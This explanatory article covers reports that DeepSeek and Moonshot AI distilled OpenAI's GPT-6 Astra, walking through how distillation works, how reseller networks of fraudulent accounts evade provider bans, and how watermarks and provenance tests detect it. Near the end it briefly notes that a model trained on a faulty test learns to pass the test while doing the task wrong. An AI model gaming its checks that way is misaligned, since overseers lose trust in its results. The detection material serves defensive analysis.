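# DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the reported distillation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (October 2026)

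## What is distillation, and who are the companies involved?

The US technology news site The Information reported on 28 October 2026 that two Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, a model from their American competitor OpenAI, to train their newest models (*OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs*). Those models are DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017, launched on 17 October, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released the week before the article. A Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), attributes the claim to people with direct knowledge of the matter.

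Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. It is an ordinary technique, and most of the argument is about who may use it on whose model.

### How developers build and sell language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its parameters, or weights, are billions or trillions of numbers that store what it has learned and together determine which token is likely to come next. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a conversation window. An "agent" that repairs software or fills in web forms is also a language model, but some of the text it produces consists of commands that other software carries out.

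Developers train such a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and developers adjust its parameters slightly after each error. This stage costs the most. The resulting model has broad knowledge but may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training makes it useful. Developers train it on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a faulty program, and the developer strengthens whatever led to a good score. Another model's outputs are mainly useful in post-training.

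Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer. For a hard problem, this reasoning trace may run to many pages, with false starts and corrections, even when the final answer is one line. Providers often withhold the trace or show only a summary, partly because a competitor's model can learn more from the trace than from the answer alone.

A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access. Consumers use an app, while businesses and programmers use an API, a paid interface through which their programs send requests and get answers. The provider charges by the token. GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million tokens produced, so a 200-token question with a 2,000-token reply cost about ten cents. A request and its reply are together called an exchange, and providers count suspected distillation in exchanges.

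The alternative is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download the open-weight model, run it, and train it further, and the original developer cannot monitor their use or cut them off. Moonshot's Kimi K3, however, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, so in practice companies with racks of specialised chips run it and others rent it from them. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models and concludes that the borrowing runs in both directions. The two kinds of borrowing differ in a way that matters to the dispute, because a developer who publishes weights has invited others to build on them.

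### What distillation is

Suppose a developer wants a weak model to get better at everyday arithmetic. The developer asks a strong model for the original price of a coat that costs £60 after a 25% discount. The strong model replies that £60 is 75% of the original price, so the coat cost £60 divided by 0.75, or £80. The developer saves the question and reply, then trains the weak model on the pair, adjusting its parameters to make that reply more likely to follow that question. A single pair changes almost nothing, but with hundreds of thousands of pairs covering many kinds of problem, the weak model improves even on questions that aren't in the collection.

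Researchers call the strong model the teacher and the weak one the student. The student's developer uses only the teacher's text, not its parameters. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill, mostly in the areas the developer chose to ask about, but does not become a replica. The teacher can also write practice tasks for the student or grade its attempts, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts both as distillation.

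Large labs routinely distill their own models. A company trains a very large model, finds it too slow and expensive for most customers, and uses its outputs to train a smaller one that it can sell for less. Anthropic calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in the same post that accuses three Chinese labs of abusing it. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that US security agencies, in a joint advisory in September 2026, also accepted the technique itself but objected to coordinated extraction through misused accounts and intermediaries.

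The dispute is over permission. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models' outputs to almost anyone, but their terms forbid customers from using those outputs to build a competing model. US companies call this prohibited use "adversarial distillation" or a "distillation attack". "Unauthorised distillation" is a plainer term, and it leaves open whether the practice is illegal.

Distillation is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary training on web text, as Fortune (2026) pointed out when Anthropic first made its accusations. A lab that saves millions of a competitor's replies and trains on them is clearly distilling. But people post chatbot answers all over the web, so a developer who gathers web text for pre-training will collect many of them without querying the chatbot. Some resemblance between two companies' models is therefore to be expected, and does not by itself show that one company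 set out to extract the other's abilities.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI, founded in San Francisco in 2015, makes ChatGPT and the GPT series. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, at first only to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, meaning that it might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited the most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. About a week after the launch, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page for business customers listed the model as available in ChatGPT Work, the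 programming tool Codex and the API.

OpenAI advertised Astra as the most intelligent model in the world. Its own launch figures, in *GPT-6 Astra*, only partly support this. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Astra scored 97.6%, against 87.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, the newest Anthropic model in the comparison. Astra also led on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, by 41.4% to 31.4%. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, Astra got 61.2 and Fable 5.1 got 65.7. Google's only entry was Gemini 3.8 Flash, from its faster, cheaper line, so the comparison is weak evidence about Google's best models. On these figures, Astra appears to have been among the strongest models on sale in September 2026, with a clear lead in mathematics and some kinds of office work but no overall lead.

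GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's best model on 17 November, three weeks after the article about DeepSeek and Moonshot. OpenAI's figures, reported by Rojas (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, show the new model scoring 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Token prices fell by a fifth, to $8 for input and $40 for output. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that Anthropic charges the same for Claude Fable 5.2.

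Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, also in San Francisco, in 2021. Its models are all named Claude, and businesses use them heavily for programming. In February 2026 Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of distilling Claude on a large scale. Much of the detailed public evidence about how such campaigns work comes from that accusation.

Google makes the Gemini models through its research division, Google DeepMind. The American agencies' September advisory lists Gemini among the models that Chinese companies had drawn on, along with Claude, GPT and Grok, which is made by Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private.

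### DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

DeepSeek is a three-year-old company based in Hangzhou and a subsidiary of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. Liang Wenfeng founded both. DeepSeek was little known abroad until January 2025, when it openly released R1, an advanced reasoning model (SiliconANGLE, 2026). R1 was cheap to use and nearly as good as the best American models of the time. DeepSeek's reputation rests largely on its practice of publishing its models' weights.

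DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised roughly 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The Information reported that month that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model had alarmed DeepSeek into raising the money. A larger round followed within months. DeepSeek has not announced the sum, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* found in company records that the new investors hold 17.3% of a business worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). That implies they invested about 106 billion yuan, close to the 105.5 billion in earlier press reports. The internet company Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL contributed the most. DeepSeek's revenue is small by comparison, at an annualised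 $400 million or more according to The Information.

Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin, former classmates at Tsinghua University, founded Beijing-based Moonshot AI in March 2023, according to The Next Web (2026). Yang had earlier worked at Carnegie Mellon University and in Meta's AI research lab. Moonshot's chatbot and the models behind it are both called Kimi. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot releases its models openly. Kimi K2.6, released in spring 2026, had about 1 trillion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer Moonshot AI raises $2B at $20B+ valuation* (2026). Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion, and China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026) reports that it has been described as the largest open-weight model in the world.

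K3 attracted customers faster than Moonshot could find computing power to serve them, and it also attracted investors. Alibaba and Tencent already held stakes. In July, Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Latest Fundraiser Lifts Valuation to USD35 Billion* that the company had raised more than $3.5 billion. By early October it was valued at about $50 billion and aimed to list on the Hong Kong stock market early in 2027, according to Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026). Its revenue was running at $300 million a year in June, according to Stanciuc's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (2026). The listing could still be delayed. *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO* (Kitson, 2026) mentions reported data-security investigations by Chinese government agencies into both Moonshot and DeepSeek.

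OpenAI and Moonshot may end up selling their models through some of the same cloud providers. OpenAI sells Astra both directly and through the cloud services of Microsoft and Amazon. China Money Network reported in September that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over hosting Kimi in return for a share of the revenue.

### How Chinese developers reach American models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China. Anthropic cites national security and also refuses to serve foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Individuals can get around these restrictions fairly easily. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which make a connection appear to come from another country.

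A lab that wants millions of replies needs a larger operation, and it can buy access to one from a reseller, or proxy service. The reseller opens many accounts with the American provider, forwards its customers' requests through them, and passes the replies back. Anthropic says that one such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The network mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation requests harder to detect. Such resellers also spread their traffic across outside cloud platforms that offer Claude. These are Anthropic's observations about its own service, and OpenAI's experience with Astra may differ in some details.

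The American provider collects its fee on each exchange, at least when the reseller pays the normal price, and in that sense The Information could describe Chinese labs as a growing customer base for Astra. But the lab's name is not on the account, so the provider has to rely on indirect signs to connect requests with DeepSeek or Moonshot. These signs include internet addresses, shared payment methods and the timing of requests, and outsiders rarely see them.

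## What did The Information report, and how strong is the evidence?

On 28 October 2026, The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot were among a growing group of Chinese customers hoping to extract Astra's capabilities. According to a Reuters summary of the article in Deccan Chronicle, both companies "relied heavily" on Astra's outputs, and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro benefited from distilling Astra.

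The full article is behind a paywall, so the claim reached most people through other outlets. The next morning, the news site RYT9 carried a Thai agency report that repeats the same points as Reuters. *DeepSeek и Moonshot обучали новые модели на ответах GPT-6 Astra, сообщают СМИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds that the companies wanted some of Astra's abilities without comparable spending on training. These articles don't corroborate one another, because they all rely on The Information, the Russian one by way of The Next Web.

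Neither the Thai nor the Russian version gives the number of exchanges or the share of training data that came from Astra, and neither describes how the labs got access. Without such figures, "heavily" is hard to interpret. It could mean that Astra wrote most of the examples DeepSeek and Moonshot used in post-training, that it supplied only the programming examples, or that it graded answers the Chinese models had written.

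The sourcing is similarly vague. Reuters describes The Information's sources as people with direct knowledge of the matter. That could mean an engineer at one of the labs, a reseller who sold access, or an OpenAI employee who had seen account records. The engineer would know what went into the training, but the reseller would know only what the lab bought. The OpenAI employee would know what someone requested, and would also have a stake in the story. The report is more credible for being specific, since it names one teacher and two students, and OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot could each contradict it.

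### What the companies have said

None of the three had commented by the morning of 29 October, according to RYT9, and the iXBT article two days later contains no reply from them. We can infer little from their silence, because a company might decline to answer anonymous claims about its training data whether or not it had broken OpenAI's terms. One that had broken them would have good reason to say nothing, particularly if, like Moonshot, it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

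American AI companies had long alleged that Moonshot extracted capabilities from their models, and they pressed the claim harder after Kimi K3 came out in July. Moonshot's head of enterprise business, Huang Zhenxin, denied it in an interview with Chinese state media, Egypt Independent reported, but new allegations from Washington followed. China's Ministry of Commerce also rejected the accusations over K3, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls the ministry's statement the first direct response from the Chinese government in its summary, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Both denials came before Astra was on sale, so they don't answer the October report.

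### Does the timing fit?

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. DeepSeek launched V4.1-Flash 1017 44 days later, on 17 October, and Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 50 days after Astra, on 23 October. Any distillation had to fit into less time than that, because most customers waited some days for access and a developer needs time to test a model before release.

That is too little time to pre-train a large model from scratch, which normally takes months, but each company already had a working model to which it could add post-training. Moonshot had released K3 on 16 July, seven weeks before Astra appeared, and the name K3.1 Pro suggests that it is a further-trained version of K3. DeepSeek had presented V4.1-Flash in September, according to Darth Sahara, and the October model is an upgrade.

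A lab could also have collected the data in time. For example, a million exchanges in 30 days would be about 33,000 a day. That is fewer than two per account per day if they were spread over 20,000 accounts, the size of the reseller network that Anthropic described. If each exchange had 2,200 tokens, the total would be 2.2 billion tokens, about 0.02% of a ten-trillion-token pre-training run. A lab with enough chips could train on that quickly.

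K3 was already strong before Astra went on sale. In July, Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed competitively with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and substantially better than OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. So even if the October report is entirely correct, Astra can account for at most the improvement from K3 to K3.1 Pro.

For the same reason, most of the other accusations against these companies have no direct bearing on this one:

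- OpenAI told US lawmakers in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). That was almost seven months before Astra.
- The US agencies' September advisory names DeepSeek and Moonshot among six Chinese companies, and ChannelNews' *US Agencies Accuse Chinese AI Firms Of Large-Scale Model Distillation* puts the activity at billions of tokens over millions of requests since 2024. The agencies issued it before either of the October models existed in public.
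- OpenAI's accusation of 30 September against people linked to Moonshot, which Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported for Semafor, concerns activity in July.

If these accusations are true, they make the October report more believable, since a company that has distilled several American models may well distill the next one. But they are only evidence of a habit, and they don't strengthen the claim about Astra for anyone who doubts them.

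### Documents and account records

The clearest proof of distillation is a developer's own description of it, and Chinese researchers have published many. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents to train a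 smaller model to do the same.

In these cases the people who trained the student model named the teacher, so nobody has to infer it. But the teachers are all much older than Astra, and none of the students is DeepSeek's or Moonshot's. The papers show that the practice is common in China and that researchers have often been open about it, but not what a company does with its main commercial model, where it has more to lose by admitting to distillation.

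Providers' account records are the next best evidence. Anthropic based its February accusation on such records, counting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A provider can see which questions an account sent, when, and in what pattern. Thousands of accounts sending variations of the same programming task look very different from ordinary customers.

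Such records still lack the customer's identity when a reseller stands in between, and they don't show how the customer used the replies. A developer might send Astra thousands of questions only to compare Astra's answers with those of its own model, and its engineers might use Astra to write software. A company could also pass its own customers' questions to an American model. Anthropic alleged in a 154-page report of 10 September that DeepSeek and Moonshot had routed sensitive user data to Claude, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Such traffic may or may not end up in training. To show that a student model was trained on the replies, the provider also needs some evidence from that model.

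Outsiders also can't check the records themselves, because providers publish only totals and selected examples. Governments have sometimes provided less evidence than that. In July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science policy office, said the United States had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable to develop K3. CyberScoop noted that Kratsios didn't explain how the government got this information.

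### Looking for the teacher in the student's text

People who have no access to the records can still question the student and compare its text with the teacher's. The best-known sign of distillation is a model that names another company when asked who made it. If a developer trains on thousands of ChatGPT replies and forgets to remove the ones that mention OpenAI, the student may learn to introduce itself as ChatGPT. This is weak evidence, however, because the web is full of conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself that way, and a model can learn the habit from those. Nor does a correct answer count against distillation, since a developer can easily delete every reply that contains the word "OpenAI".

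Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of a common source than shared correct answers. Any two good models will give the correct boiling point of water, but there are many ways to get a question wrong, so two models that repeatedly give the same unusual wrong answer probably got it from a common source. That source may be an error on a popular website in both models' pre-training data rather than distillation, so the tester needs to know how often unrelated models make the same mistakes.

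Similar phrasing calls for the same caution, because both labs' models were presumably trained on a great deal of older GPT text from the web. If Astra writes somewhat like its predecessors, a Chinese model could sound like Astra without being trained on any of its output.

Astra's recent release makes K3.1 Pro easier to test. K3 came out in July, too early to have been trained on Astra's text, so it can serve as a control. Suppose, using invented numbers, that K3 and Astra give the same wrong answer on 30 of 100 hard questions that both get wrong. If K3.1 Pro and Astra agree on 45 of 100 such questions, and K3.1 Pro's agreement with Claude or Gemini has not risen similarly, then something specific to Astra probably entered the training between July and October. A tester could run this comparison on the real models. V4.1-Flash is harder to test this way because DeepSeek presented the earlier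 version in September, when Astra may already have been on sale.

Even a clear shift towards Astra could have an innocent explanation. Moonshot may have added recent web pages to update the model's knowledge, and by October those pages would have included Astra's answers. It may have bought training examples from a supplier whose workers used Astra without telling anyone. AsiaOne describes Chinese companies building software to automate distillation and specialist workers preparing the training material, so the lab that trains a model need not be the one that collects the answers from the model being copied. Moonshot could also have used output from a third model that had itself been trained on Astra's answers.

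Reasoning traces would be better evidence than answers if outsiders could compare them. Providers such as OpenAI largely keep them off the web, so a close match over many pages would be hard to explain by ordinary web text. Some similarity is still likely, because developers reward their models for solving much the same mathematics and programming problems, and models trained that way tend to develop similar habits, such as stopping to check a result. The larger obstacle is that OpenAI hides Astra's full traces. Outsiders can read a Chinese model's reasoning but have no complete Astra traces to compare it with, so only OpenAI can make the comparison properly.

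### Statistical tests and their errors

A provenance test measures these resemblances. The tester collects replies from several possible teachers to the same large set of questions, then trains a program to recognise which teacher wrote each reply, which may involve word frequencies, sentence patterns or layout. The tester then runs the program on the student's replies and records which teacher it identifies as the source most often.

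Such a program always picks a teacher from its list, so the result can mislead if the true teacher is missing or the student learned from several. If Kratsios was right about K3, K3.1 Pro could carry traces of Claude from its first round of training and of Astra from its second. The test would also have to distinguish Astra from older OpenAI models, which is likely to be harder than distinguishing OpenAI's models from Anthropic's.

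The strength of a positive result as evidence depends mostly on the test's false-alarm rate. Suppose a test flags 90% of the models that trained on Astra and wrongly flags 5% of those that did not. A positive result is then 18 times as likely for a distilled model as for another, so someone who was 50% sure that a model was distilled should now be about 95% sure. But if older GPT text on the web raises the false-alarm rate to 30%, the same result is only three times as likely, and that person should be 75% sure. To learn the true rate, a tester needs many otherwise similar models that are known not to have trained on Astra, which are scarce among recent models. A good score on small models trained in a laboratory for the purpose may be weak evidence that the test works on a commercial model with a secret and mixed training history.

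Other tests compare models' weights to check whether one model is a modified copy of another. Those tests are irrelevant to this dispute, because distillation doesn't copy any of the teacher's parameters into the student.

Developers can also disguise the text before training on it. The Shanghai researchers translated o1's answers, and the Alibaba team refined and scored the responses it had collected, both to improve quality. Translation and rewriting remove much of the wording that a test depends on but keep the method for solving the problem, so a negative result is weak evidence that no distillation took place.

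The provider can prepare a stronger test by watermarking its model's output. In a typical scheme, a secret key divides the possible next words into two groups at each step, and the model favours one group too slightly for readers to notice. A student model trained on enough of this text picks up a faint version of the preference, which the provider can use the key to look for across many thousands of words. Ordinary web text could also carry some of the watermark into a model that wasn't distilled, so the provider has to consider the strength of the signal as well as its presence.

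OpenAI could run a test that deals with this problem too, provided it has kept the replies it sent to suspicious accounts and can run the student's published weights. For each question, it would take the reply Astra actually sent, have Astra write nine new ones, and check which of the ten the student model assigns the highest probability. If the student never trained on the sent replies, nothing should distinguish them from the new ones, so they should rank first about 100 times in 1,000 questions. If they ranked first 150 times, luck would be a very poor explanation, because it would produce a result that high less than once in a million attempts.

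Such a result would link specific exchanges with Astra to a specific model. Astra output found elsewhere on the web could not explain it unless someone had posted those same replies. The result would still not identify who ran the accounts. A developer who rewrote the replies, or used Astra only to grade answers, might also leave no such evidence.

### What is public about the two models

For V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the public evidence consists of The Information's unnamed sources and circumstances that fit their account. The timing makes their account possible, and American companies and officials had accused both developers of similar conduct before. Two days after the report, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) described the allegations as unverified by publicly available technical evidence. OpenAI's September accusation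 relied on its own account records, but those cover July and involve earlier models. Comparable evidence for Astra would be account records from September and October, matched against the weights of the two student models, and only OpenAI holds such records in full.

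## What are Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1017?

Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 1017 are further-trained versions of two models already released, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. Neither company redesigned its model, so the earlier version of each gives a baseline for judging what the extra training achieved. By the developers' parameter counts, K3.1 Pro is about five times the size of V4.1-Flash 1017, and each output token costs at least eight times as much.

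### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 through its apps and API. It published the weights on 4 November, the deadline it had set itself. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a post-trained version of K3, so its size and design come from K3.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot rounds up to "3T-class". Its layers contain 896 small networks called experts, and for each token the model selects 16 of them, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. Two further experts process every token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a developer store a great deal in a model without running all of it for every token. In a conventional model, each new token must be compared with everything before it, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. About three quarters of K3's layers use a method that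 avoids this growth. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported in July that Moonshot claimed the new architecture delivered 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of computing. Intelligence has no agreed unit, however.

K3.1 Pro takes text and images as input and produces text. Its context window, the amount of material it can process at once, is a million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages.

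Kimi K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than K3 cost, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). That is a fifth of Astra's price at launch and, as Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) points out, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's leading models. A "Highspeed" version runs two to three times as fast for twice the price. Before the weights came out, Franzen also reported that Moonshot would release them under an open licence.

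K3.1 Pro's long outputs partly offset its low price. It generated 150 million tokens on the tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The average task cost $2.11.

### DeepSeek V4.1-Flash before 17 October

DeepSeek uses the name "Flash" for its smaller, cheaper models, but V4.1-Flash replaced its flagship, V4-Pro. DeepSeek retired V4-Pro when it launched V4.1-Flash on 10 September, and arranged for the new model to answer all V4-Pro requests from the following Monday, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4.1-Flash beat V4-Pro on coding and agent tasks, and it rivalled Claude Opus 5 on coding but trailed it on hard reasoning. Nobody outside the company had verified these scores at that point.

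The model has 552 billion parameters in its main part and was, in DeepSeek's words, the smallest of a "new architecture family". Its most unusual feature is that it uses fewer parameters to read than to write. Text that the user sends passes through only the first half of its 40 layers, so the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide from an open-source project that makes software for running language models. Another 196 billion parameters are in lookup tables, which store information about sequences of two to four tokens. The download is about 511 gigabytes, which fits on a single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips.

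Cheap input matters most for agents, which reread the same files and instructions many times. According to Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026), DeepSeek's off-peak rates per million tokens were $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for input that it had recently processed and stored. Peak rates were double. Rereading 500,000 tokens of program code 100 times would cost 15 cents at DeepSeek's off-peak rate for stored input and $10 at K3.1 Pro's rate of $0.20 per million.

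V4.1-Flash also has a million-token context window and can interpret images. DeepSeek published the weights at launch under the permissive MIT licence, which allows commercial use.

V4.1-Flash was still well behind Astra on difficult agent work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether an agent can complete realistic jobs by typing commands, OpenAI reported 57.9% for Astra and DeepSeek reported 31.2% for V4.1-Flash. DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* noted that DeepSeek's comparison table had no column for Astra, which OpenAI had released a week earlier.

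### What changed with "1017"

The "1017" in the model's name is a date, 17 October. DeepSeek had labelled an update of an earlier model "0731" in the same way. 1017 has the same architecture, settings and method of dividing text into tokens as V4.1-Flash, and vLLM's guide describes it as a minor update in which "only the weights change". A company already running V4.1-Flash could switch by changing the model's name in one command.

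In its release note, DeepSeek (2026) promised that the model would score higher on benchmarks, complete tasks faster and produce shorter outputs than the previous version. It mainly emphasised building complete software projects from scratch, with examples including a browser-based racing game, a 3D model of the Forbidden City and a recreation of the video game *Portal 2*. DeepSeek also optimised the model for several programming tools, including its own and Tencent's CodeBuddy. The note linked to the new weights, which DeepSeek again offered under the MIT licence.

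vLLM's guide gives two of DeepSeek's before-and-after scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0 the model rose from 31.2% to 42.3%, which means it completed about a third more of the tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many academic subjects, it rose from 36.8% to 42.6% without the use of tools such as web search. DeepSeek reported gains in interpreting images as well.

These are large gains for an update to a small, cheap model after 37 days. The Information's *DeepSeek's Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* reported that significant improvements had brought the model closer to the frontier. Artificial Analysis, an outside testing firm, gave 1017 a score of 45 on its Intelligence Index, according to SnipVote's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (Max)* (2026), an AI-written digest of the firm's results. The digest lists prices of $0.30 for input and $1.20 for output,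 which match the September model's peak rates, so DeepSeek seems not to have charged more for the better version.

SnipVote also reports that 1017 used 210 million tokens on the index. Although its outputs were shorter than its predecessor's, it still used more tokens than K3.1 Pro, which used 150 million. At DeepSeek's peak price, 1017's tokens cost about $250, while K3.1 Pro's cost $1,500.

### The scores side by side

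The table compares each model with its predecessor and, where a comparable figure exists, with Astra. Independent scores come from Artificial Analysis. Franzen collected the Kimi figures, except those in the last Kimi row, which come from Moonshot itself.

| Test | Tested by | Before | After | Change | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kimi K3 → K3.1 Pro** | | | | | |
| Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | Independent | 44 | 55 | +11 | 53 |
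| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (agent tasks on a computer) | Independent | 13% | 67% | +54 | about 58% (developers' figures) |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | Independent | 58% | 73% | +15 | – |
| GDPval-AA (professional work, Elo rating) | Independent | 1,534 | 1,846 | +312 | – |
| CyberGym-E2E-AA (software security) | Independent | 58% | 95% | +37 | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | Independent | 47% | 52% | +5 | – |
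| CritPt (physics research problems) | Independent | 23% | 25% | +2 | – |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | Independent | 59% | 61% | +2 | – |
| Kimi Code Bench 3.0 Long-horizon | Moonshot | 55.95% | 61.2% | +5.25 | – |
| **DeepSeek V4.1-Flash → 1017** | | | | | |
| Intelligence Index | Independent | – | 45 | – | 53 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | DeepSeek | 31.2% | 42.3% | +11.1 | about 58% (developers' figures) |
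| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | DeepSeek | 36.8% | 42.6% | +5.8 | – |

Astra's score of 53 on the Intelligence Index is lower than the 61.2 that OpenAI published in September, probably because the scale had changed by October. Artificial Analysis occasionally revises the index to replace tests that have become too easy. Willison's figures of 53 for Astra and 55 for K3.1 Pro are from the same week, so they can be compared.

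Terminal-Bench scores need more caution because they depend partly on the harness, the program that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. DeepSeek tested the September version of V4.1-Flash with several harnesses on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and DataNorth reports that it scored 74.2 with the best of them and 65.6 with OpenAI's Codex. That 8.6-point gap is not much smaller than the 11.1 points that 1017 gained on Terminal-Bench. If DeepSeek used the same harness before and after, the gain is real, but the comparison with Astra's 58% remains rough. Moonshot's own Terminal-Bench figure for K3.1 Pro, 65.7%, is close to the independent 67%, so Moonshot probably didn't inflate it.

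Moonshot also compared K3.1 Pro with Astra on other tests. K3.1 Pro was ahead on SWE-Marathon, a long programming test (51.7 to 42.5), and on analyzing financial documents (64.4 to 54.4). It was slightly ahead on Agents' Last Exam and slightly behind on reconstructing 3D objects. On Terminal-Bench Science, which tests agents on scientific computing, it was far behind (38.1 to 68.1). Franzen cautions that Moonshot combined its own test results with scores obtained elsewhere under different conditions. That could explain a gap of a few points but hardly one of 30, and Moonshot has little reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness.

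### What the developers say about the training

Both companies credit reinforcement learning. Moonshot says it used "substantially larger post-training compute" than for K3 and trained the model on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Most of its explanation is about engineering, such as running many attempts in parallel and checking the quality of the practice tasks. These checks matter because a model trained on a task with a faulty test learns to pass the test even if it does the task wrong.

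In this account, Moonshot mentions Astra and Claude only as rivals to compare scores with. It doesn't say who wrote the practice tasks or whether the model saw worked solutions before it began practising. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot did disclose removing hacking material from the training data.

DeepSeek says only that 1017 uses "reinforcement learning with self-feedback" to get better at developing whole projects. It doesn't define self-feedback, but the term usually means that the model judges its own attempts. For example, the model might build a racing game, look at images of the result, find that the car drives through walls, and give that attempt a lower score. If this is what DeepSeek means, its own model, not Astra, did the grading in this part of the training. DeepSeek doesn't say where the project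 ideas and any example solutions came from.

The release note does not list any other company's model as a source of training data. It mentions Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming tools, only because DeepSeek's search service works with them. DeepSeek had credited the original V4.1-Flash to new pre-training methods and more reinforcement learning.

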